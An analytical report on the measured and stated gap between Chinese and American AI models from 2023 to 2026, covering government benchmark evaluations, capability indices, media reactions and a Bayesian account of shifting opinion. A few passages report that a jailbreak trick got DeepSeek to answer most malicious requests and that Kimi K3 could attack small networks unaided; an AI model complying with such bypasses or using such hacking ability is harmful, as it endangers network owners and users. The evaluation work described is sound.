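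DeepSeek's models were better signals. They had done well in SuperCLUE's tests of June and October 2024, and V2 had set off a price war. V3's low cost was not unique, since Kai-Fu Lee had made a similar claim for his own company's model that December. Overlooking DeepSeek, as Schmidt did in July, was understandable for most of 2024 because Alibaba, Zhipu and others had similar scores. It became much harder to excuse after November 20, when DeepSeek put a reasoning model online for anyone to test and said that an open version was coming.

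## Official tests and further reversals of opinion, mid-2025 to December 2026

After R1, the American government began testing Chinese models and publishing the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned this work to CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department. Officials could now cite scores instead of estimates that nobody could check, such as Raimondo's "couple of years". By the summer of 2026, American and British tests put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind, depending on the model and the subject. Opinion swung more widely than the test results. That July, several prominent Americans concluded from a new Chinese model that their country's lead had gone, and by late November journalists were writing that Chinese companies might soon be nine months behind.

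### The first American evaluations

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The announcement did not give the lag in months, so "far" was Lutnick's own summary of very uneven results.

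The unevenness shows in the scores CAISI published in December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a new open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The table lists most of these scores, which are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber security | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
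| Cybench | Cyber security | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Lutnick's phrase was fair about hacking, where V3.1 was 29 and 34 points behind GPT-5 in the two cyber tests, but wrong about general knowledge, where it was less than a point behind. V3.1 also beat Opus 4, from the American company Anthropic, in both mathematics tests.

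He also counted DeepSeek's poor security as a weakness. When testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters to anyone choosing a model for a business, but it has little to do with who leads, because refusing fewer requests does not make a model less capable.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement was modest on Cybench and software repair, but Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and about seven points higher on each mathematics test, and it beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. More usefully, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the frontier, so outsiders could no longer judge the country by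 DeepSeek alone.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model so far and about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

To combine tests of unequal difficulty, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that researchers developed for school and university examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

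p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which also lets it compare models that took different tests. CAISI's scale works like Chatbot Arena's, with tasks in place of rival models, so each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

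V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI based its estimate of the lag on that gap. V4's score was also close to the 749 scored by GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and the two scores' ranges of uncertainty overlap.

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
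| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

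DeepSeek's report implied a lag of about two months, because V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected. CAISI's table partly supports this. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and was a point behind on a fifth, but it fell far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. These three tests carried about half of the total weight, because CAISI weighted its five subjects equally and cyber security and abstract reasoning had only one test each.

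There are good reasons to take the three tests seriously. CAISI built PortBench itself, kept it private, and used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders could have seen, so contamination is very unlikely to have helped any developer. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. The mathematics tests, by contrast, were almost too easy to separate the models. However, CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a sample of the tasks, and leaving out abstract reasoning would have made the gap smaller.

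The Decoder objected that CAISI probably had a political agenda and that its report showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, showed a roughly constant one. CAISI and Artificial Analysis disagree less than this suggests. CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag, and The Decoder inferred the widening from the chart. A political motive also does not explain why CAISI's next evaluation was more favourable to a Chinese company.

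### GLM-5.2 and the cyber tests

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and said it performed between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the assessment judged it similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about four months behind.

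Some of China's apparent two-month gain since April may come from changes in the tests. CAISI gives scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 on eight tests. The two models were within about two points of each other on seven of them, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the other, CTF-Archive-Diamond. The new assessment had no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas, and it added a cyber test that V4 had not been given. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than that between most of the leading models in mathematics.

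Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had used outside data in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to estimate that open-weight models were generally four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026, it published its own results for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Both of the new open-weight models were Chinese and the closed models were American, so the newer figure is also an estimate of the gap between the two countries in hacking.

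The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Chinese model | Tester | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
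| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

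The headline range of four to seven months doesn't quite cover all of the institute's results. In the simulated network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months old and had never been the best at hacking. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. It also warns against applying any of the figures to other abilities.

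The British researchers wanted to know the lag because it is the time defenders have to prepare. Developers of closed models can monitor users and ban them, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A match with an older model, however, doesn't show how long the next match will take. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever seen. Neither GLM-5.2 nor V4 had equalled them, and the institute declined to predict when an open-weight model would.

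### The reaction to Kimi K3

In early July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". On July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that the model, built by a company of about 300 people, had equalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in early assessments, though not the newer Fable 5.

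Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day and opened by saying that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. It said American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, in the newsletter Flanders-China, put the remaining gap at a "couple of weeks" in its headline. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, in Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, gave the more moderate estimate that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a figure that was itself debated, to perhaps three to five.

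Axios relied mostly on Arena, the new name of Chatbot Arena. K3 had ranked first there in front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also placed above Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking and cost 40% less. These were real achievements, but voters can judge how a web page looks far more easily than whether a program is sound. Axios also wrote that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". For Opus 4.8, that counts from June, when Anthropic replaced it as its flagship. The lag is longer if counted from the model's release.

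David Sacks, a White House technology adviser and AI investor, called the result "concerning". He was arguing for light regulation at the time, and Axios connected the result to that argument in its headline, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A dissenting opinion piece, summarised in OODAloop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, argued that K3 was a good model but not a frontier one, and that it probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

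The American and British testers could check that last claim within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the best American models. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

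The dissenter was therefore right that K3 was not at the frontier in this field, but underestimated the danger. K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself. They had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Those safeguards are on in the versions the public gets, while K3's did not stop it from helping, so the gap could be smaller for an ordinary criminal than the tests measured.

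Americans also disagreed about who deserved credit for K3. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, one participant said that the three leading American laboratories and the White House had all accused China of distillation on a massive scale, and that K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. K3 could have learned to do this from ordinary web pages, though. Anthropic's own records were better evidence. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model learned from them. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

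K3 fell from third place on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release to ninth two months later, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report of September 15. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models. One company can hold several places on the index, so a fall of six places sounds worse than it is. K3 had still clearly lost ground, though the article's headline said that China was closing the gap.

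### Percentages in the autumn

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, put the gap at an average of 10% to 15% over a year, then 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

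China Daily doesn't explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the percentage. Its article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was still far higher. The two figures must measure different things, so 3% is a record only within Bloomberg's own series. Both are gaps in scores, so China could still be several months behind.

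Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models. He cited no test for either figure. His estimate of the earlier lag agreed with the one Schmidt and Joe Tsai had given in 2024, which Chinese test results had already contradicted at the time. His estimate of the current lag was about what DeepSeek's own report implied for V4 and much shorter than what CAISI measured.

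Others in the same article were more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a government research academy for information technology, said that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities and could be better in Chinese, but were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. CAISI's scores show a similar pattern, with V4 close to the leaders on science questions and far behind on long programming tasks. Yu also said that Chinese chips still used many different software systems, the same complaint that Premier Li Qiang had read on a slide in 2024. Tang Jie of Tsinghua, the founder of Zhipu, thought China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of models. These reservations appeared under a triumphant headline in China Daily, a state newspaper, which suggests that they were not controversial in China.

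Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, focused more on what the leading models could do to China than on who led. In an article published on September 13, he named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could help people find weaknesses in computer systems and "weaponize" them. ABC News quotes no estimate of the gap from him, but his examples of dangerous hacking ability both came from American companies, two months after Americans had announced that K3 had caught up.

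### Chip rules and delayed releases

Opinion shifted again in late November, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* said that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and the article argued that new chip rules and better defences against distillation could raise the figure to nine. The nine-month figure is a forecast that depends on those restrictions working, and Tom's Hardware doesn't name the person who made it. The same article mentions an estimate by Epoch AI that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Measured from that estimate, a nine-month gap would be an increase of two to three months, rather than three to six.

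The article also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the latest Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is 28% lower. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Comparing these standings with K3's third place in July therefore mixes changes in the models with changes in the index. Separating the two would require scores for the same models under both the old and new methods.

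Reuters reported more specific evidence in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published in The Business Times. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 required licences for providing Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Renting such chips had been one of the main ways to get around the export controls. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model and the new rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

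The sources were anonymous, but the details deserve some weight because delays embarrass the companies, though they could also help the companies ask Beijing for chips. If Moonshot took 12 months to release its next major model and no other Chinese company released a comparable one first, the Chinese lag just before that release would be about six months longer than on the old schedule. Another company might well do so. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November with only 750 billion parameters and claimed that a new design made it as good as models three or four times the size, whereas Wu Dao 2.0 had been promoted five years earlier for having so many parameters.

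It is harder to establish how much China would lose without American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimated that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories. It compared Chinese companies to cyclists riding behind a leader, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had in 2023. The advantage of following includes distillation, published research, proven ways of saving computation, specialised training data and stolen secrets. No test can confirm the estimate, since Chinese companies have never had to work without American examples.

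### Whether the model gap is the right measure

By the end of 2026, much of American policy depended on the size of the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as they were ahead of China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more.

Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had published Ding and Xiao's study, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Qian reported in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer. Qian thought the model gap was the right measure for this purpose, but that Americans kept replacing it with others. Tests had put China months behind throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying it was catching up because it had more engineers, electricity or data, or because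 its models were cheap and popular.

Qian disputed the first three. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Chinese accounts for about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

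Popularity is a more serious challenge to the model gap, because a cheap model may have a greater effect on the world than a slightly better one that few people can afford. Axios made this argument about K3. In the 30 days before October 8, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, and was the most-used model there. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* attributed the spread of Chinese models to near-frontier performance at a fraction of the price. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched V3.1 for 35% less on average, but in 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

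OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, so its figures exaggerate the Chinese share of the wider market. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A government worried about exports should watch usage, but one worried about the first model able to carry out a serious cyberattack needs to know which country has the most capable system.

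80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and the risks of AI, put China about six and a half months behind in model ability but estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to twelve months, a 16-fold advantage equals a lead of two to four years. The two figures are compatible because American companies divide their chips among many laboratories and hundreds of millions of users, so no single model gets 16 times the computation, and Chinese companies need less computation because they follow American work. The difference in computing power would matter more if American companies made their models harder to copy or used spare chips to automate their own research.

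People who agree on the size of the gap still draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. The ChinaTalk article started from a lead of six to seven months and argued that the United States had room to slow down, because if American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have six months' less fresh material to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. Qian doubted that any figure would satisfy people who feared losing. Americans who wanted stricter chip rules had told Qian that a larger lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, but they could not say how large it would have to be.

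## How stated gaps compare with measured lags, and why releases move opinion

Until late 2024, most numerical estimates of China's lag were too large. After that, the best-known mistakes were underestimates. Checking the estimates requires a measure that covers several years and treats both countries alike, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index comes closest to that.

### Epoch AI's seven months

Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

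The index puts 41 benchmarks on a single scale, so that Epoch AI can compare models released years apart even if no single test suits both. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one CAISI later used on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI gave every task a difficulty, whereas Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks and gives each one a slope as well as a difficulty. A model's expected score is

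score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

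A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published results. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since a test that a model fails or passes completely says little about the model's capability.

The table shows how long Chinese developers took to match some of the leading American models on Epoch AI's scores. Scores within one point count as equal.

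| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 4 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 4 |
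| o3 | April 2025 | none by December 2025 | – | at least 8 |

China needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but only about four or five months to match each of the next four models. The lag then grew again. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model of the year, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was still about a point and a half below o3.

The 14-month lag may be too high. Epoch AI can score only models that have enough test results, and its table contains nothing from Baidu or iFlytek. The Chinese series begins in June 2023 with Baichuan1-7B, a small open-weight model that Epoch AI leaves out of the calculation because it was probably not China's best. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, from February 2024, has no index score. If Baidu's Ernie 4.0 was roughly as good as GPT-4, as the Hong Kong tests in English suggested, the lag was seven months.

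Unreleased models introduce an error of unknown size into the measured lags. Counting o3 from its announcement instead of its release would raise China's lag at the end of 2025 from eight months to 12. Chinese laboratories had unreleased models too, such as the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3.

Epoch AI also gives some models a single score for several versions. DeepSeek-V3's original release and an update three months later share a score, so part of the ability credited to December 2024 may have arrived in March 2025. A single scale also hides differences between subjects. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the index to four skills because benchmark scores appear to depend on more than one kind of ability. CAISI's uneven results for V4 support that view.

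For 2026, Epoch AI's closest figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI reported that from January the best open-weight models were behind by four months on average, and by eight index points. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

The two numbers look inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so an eight-point gap should correspond to a lag of about seven months. They probably differ because American progress comes in jumps. A much better model widens the score gap by several points on the day it appears, but the time it has been ahead is counted only from that day.

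### Stanford's vanishing score gap

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes an annual AI Index that compares the best Chinese and American model scores as of the same date. In its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, HAI reported that the gap between the two countries' models had closed, and gave the American lead on four benchmarks in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Subject | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
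|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions with text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |

The gap between US and Chinese models on MMLU fell by 98% during 2024, but on Epoch AI's index it fell by only about a third. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 led 01.AI's Yi-34B, then the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index, by 8.5 points. At the end of 2024, o1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 5.8 points.

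Epoch AI's formula shows how both results can be right. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.21, a Chinese model with a capability of 120 scores 50%, and an American model eight index points better scores 84%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both models gain 15 index points, they score 96% and 99%, a gap of three percentage points. The American model is still eight index points ahead, but the test has become too easy to show the difference. Stanford HAI itself listed MMLU and HumanEval among the benchmarks that models had outgrown. The largest remaining gap was on MMMU, where models still had more room to improve.

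Some of the narrowing that Stanford reported was real. The lag that Epoch AI measured also shrank during 2024, and SuperCLUE's Chinese-language tests showed the same trend. But a reader who knew only the MMLU figure would have thought the two countries were level in December 2024, when no Chinese company had released a model as good as OpenAI's o1.

The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), relied on Chatbot Arena, by then called Arena. It concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. This is the source of the 2.7% lead that China Daily cited.

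A percentage lead in Arena ratings is meaningless because only the differences between ratings determine the predicted results. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would leave those predictions unchanged but reduce the American lead to 1.6%. The 39-point difference gives Claude an expected score of 56% against the Chinese model, so users only slightly preferred Claude on the requests they happened to make.

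The starting point makes the change look larger than it was, because Stanford's chart compares OpenAI's flagship with ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model with six billion parameters that was small enough for hobbyists to run. Fortune (2026) noted that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and China's best model had fewer than 1,000. A gap of that size gives GPT-4 an expected score of at least 85%.

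The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index give different gaps for February 2025. The 2025 edition put American models at 1,385 points and Chinese models at 1,362, a lead of 23, according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*. The 2026 edition, which used ratings adjusted for the style of the answers, put them at 1,405 and 1,400, a lead of five. Stanford HAI also wrote in one passage that DeepSeek had briefly surpassed the top American systems, and in another that R1 had trailed o1 by those five points.

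The 2026 edition came out the same month CAISI tested V4 and put China eight months behind. The lag deserves more weight when the question is what the most capable model can do. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks a model can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a country with a seven-month lead has models that can complete tasks 3.4 times as long, even if voters comparing the two countries' chatbots can hardly tell them apart.

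### Eight estimates against the record

Comparing a stated gap with Epoch AI's data requires finding where the best Chinese model at the time ranked among successive American models. It usually fell between two of them. When R1 came out, it was better than o1-preview, which was four months old, but worse than o1, which had been on sale for five weeks. R1's lag was therefore between one and four months. Epoch AI's published minimum of four months is consistent with counting from o1-preview.

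The table gives such a range where possible. In May and June 2023 the index had no useful Chinese score, so the first two rows show how long China took to match the American model in question. The Triolo and Schaefer row does the same for GPT-4, because their estimate was about that model.

| Date | Speaker | Stated gap in months | Lag in Epoch AI's data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Experts quoted by Jiang | 18–36 behind ChatGPT | 11 | Too high, unless they meant the average company |
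| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 24–36 | 14 (GPT-4) | Too high as a current lag |
| November 2023 | Zhou Hongyi | 12–18 | 8–11 | Slightly too high |
| December 2023 | Gina Raimondo | About 24 | 9–12 | Too high, unless she meant chips |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | 24 | 13–16 | Too high |
| June 2024 | Triolo and Schaefer | About 15 | 14 (GPT-4) | Right |
| December 2024 | Eric Schmidt | 0 | 3–7 | Too low |
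| July 2026 | Axios | 0 | About 4 | Too low |

The last lag is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in 2026. If Kimi K3 equalled Claude Opus 4.8 in general ability, its own lag was only the 49 days that scaling01 counted between their release dates, but scaling01 doubted that the benchmarks showed K3 had caught up.

The early ranges are rough. Epoch AI gives Yi-34B a score of 117, with an uncertainty range from 108 to 122. The score for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, comes from versions that OpenAI released later. Even fairly large errors would not change the verdicts, though. If American laboratories had been holding back models six months ahead of those on sale, the lag would have been 19 to 22 months, and Tsai's figure would still be too high. If Ernie 4.0 had matched GPT-4 in October 2023, the estimates of that winter would be further off than they appear in the table.

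Some of the speakers were comparing something other than each country's best language models. Jiang's experts compared China's "industry" with ChatGPT, and by the end of 2023 that industry included more than 100 models, most of them much weaker than the best. An average Chinese company could easily have been two years behind. Raimondo had just been talking about semiconductor design, which language benchmarks don't measure.

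If Toner, Xiao and Ding meant that China would need at least two or three years to catch up with the advancing American frontier, Epoch AI's data support them, because no Chinese model had caught up by December 2025. But their estimate of "years, not months" was wrong as a description of where China stood in June 2023. Ding's own answer to Asterisk that month, perhaps a year, was much closer.

For part of 2024, China's lag was hard to measure because the American frontier had barely moved. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 almost a year later, so a small difference in a Chinese model's score could change its lag by a year. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5, which put China's lag somewhere between four and a half and 16 months when Liang Wenfeng mentioned the common figure of one or two years in July 2024. Estimates of six months and one year were both defensible.

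This defence doesn't work for Schmidt's estimates. In spring 2024 he said China was two or three years behind, when its best model trailed by at most about 17 months. By December he said China had caught up, when it was still at least three months behind. He was right that the gap had shrunk, but he overstated the change by roughly a factor of two.

### How far one release should move an estimate

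A large change of mind after a single release can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that China is six months behind and an 80% chance that it is 24 months behind. The expected lag is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 24 = 20.4 months. A Chinese company then releases a model of a kind that would have a probability of 0.5 if the lag were six months, but only 0.05 if it were 24. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the short lag is

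(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

and the expected lag falls to 0.71 × 6 + 0.29 × 24, or about 11.1 months. The observer's estimate has dropped by more than nine months in a day. The true lag was six or 24 months all along.

How far the estimate moves depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

| Initial probability of the six-month lag | Expected lag before | Expected lag after | Change |
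|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4 | 11.1 | −9.3 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 7.6 | −7.4 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 6.2 | −1.6 |

A release that shocks people who were confident of a long American lead hardly affects those who already believed the lead was short. The reaction to R1 fits this pattern, since developers who had tried DeepSeek's earlier models had less to revise than investors who had never heard of the company.

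Quiet periods change the estimate much less. If the observer who started at 20% waits and no such model appears, the expected lag rises from 20.4 months to 21.9. Estimates revised this way therefore tend to rise slowly and then fall suddenly. Over many cases the small rises and large falls cancel out, so the pattern is not a sign of bias.

How far the expected lag falls also depends on the assumption that the release was ten times as likely under the short lag as under the long one. Distillation weakens that assumption, because if a country that is far behind can copy much of a rival's ability, a strong model is weaker evidence that the country is close. Much of the argument over who deserved credit for Kimi K3 was about how likely such a release was under the long lag. If that probability were 0.25 instead of 0.05, the probability of the short lag would rise only to 33%, and the expected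 lag would fall to 18 months.

Under Bayes' rule, this observer's estimate can't fall below six months, because six was the shortest lag the observer considered possible. Schmidt and Axios lowered their estimates to zero, probably because they treated a model close to the American leaders as if it had equalled them. They may instead have thought zero possible from the start, but then it is strange that Schmidt gave a figure of two or three years without qualification.

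### Why opinion shifts when it does

The largest improvements in Chinese models did not produce the largest shifts in opinion. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V2 raised the best Chinese score by 8.3 points in May 2024, V3 raised it by 7.3 in December and R1 by only 2.8 in January 2025. V2 also ended six months without a new Chinese record. Yet Schmidt told an audience in July 2024 that the United States was in better shape than he had expected, and the stock market fell after R1, the smallest of the three gains. R1's actual gain may have been larger because V3's score includes a later update, but this does not affect V2's gain.

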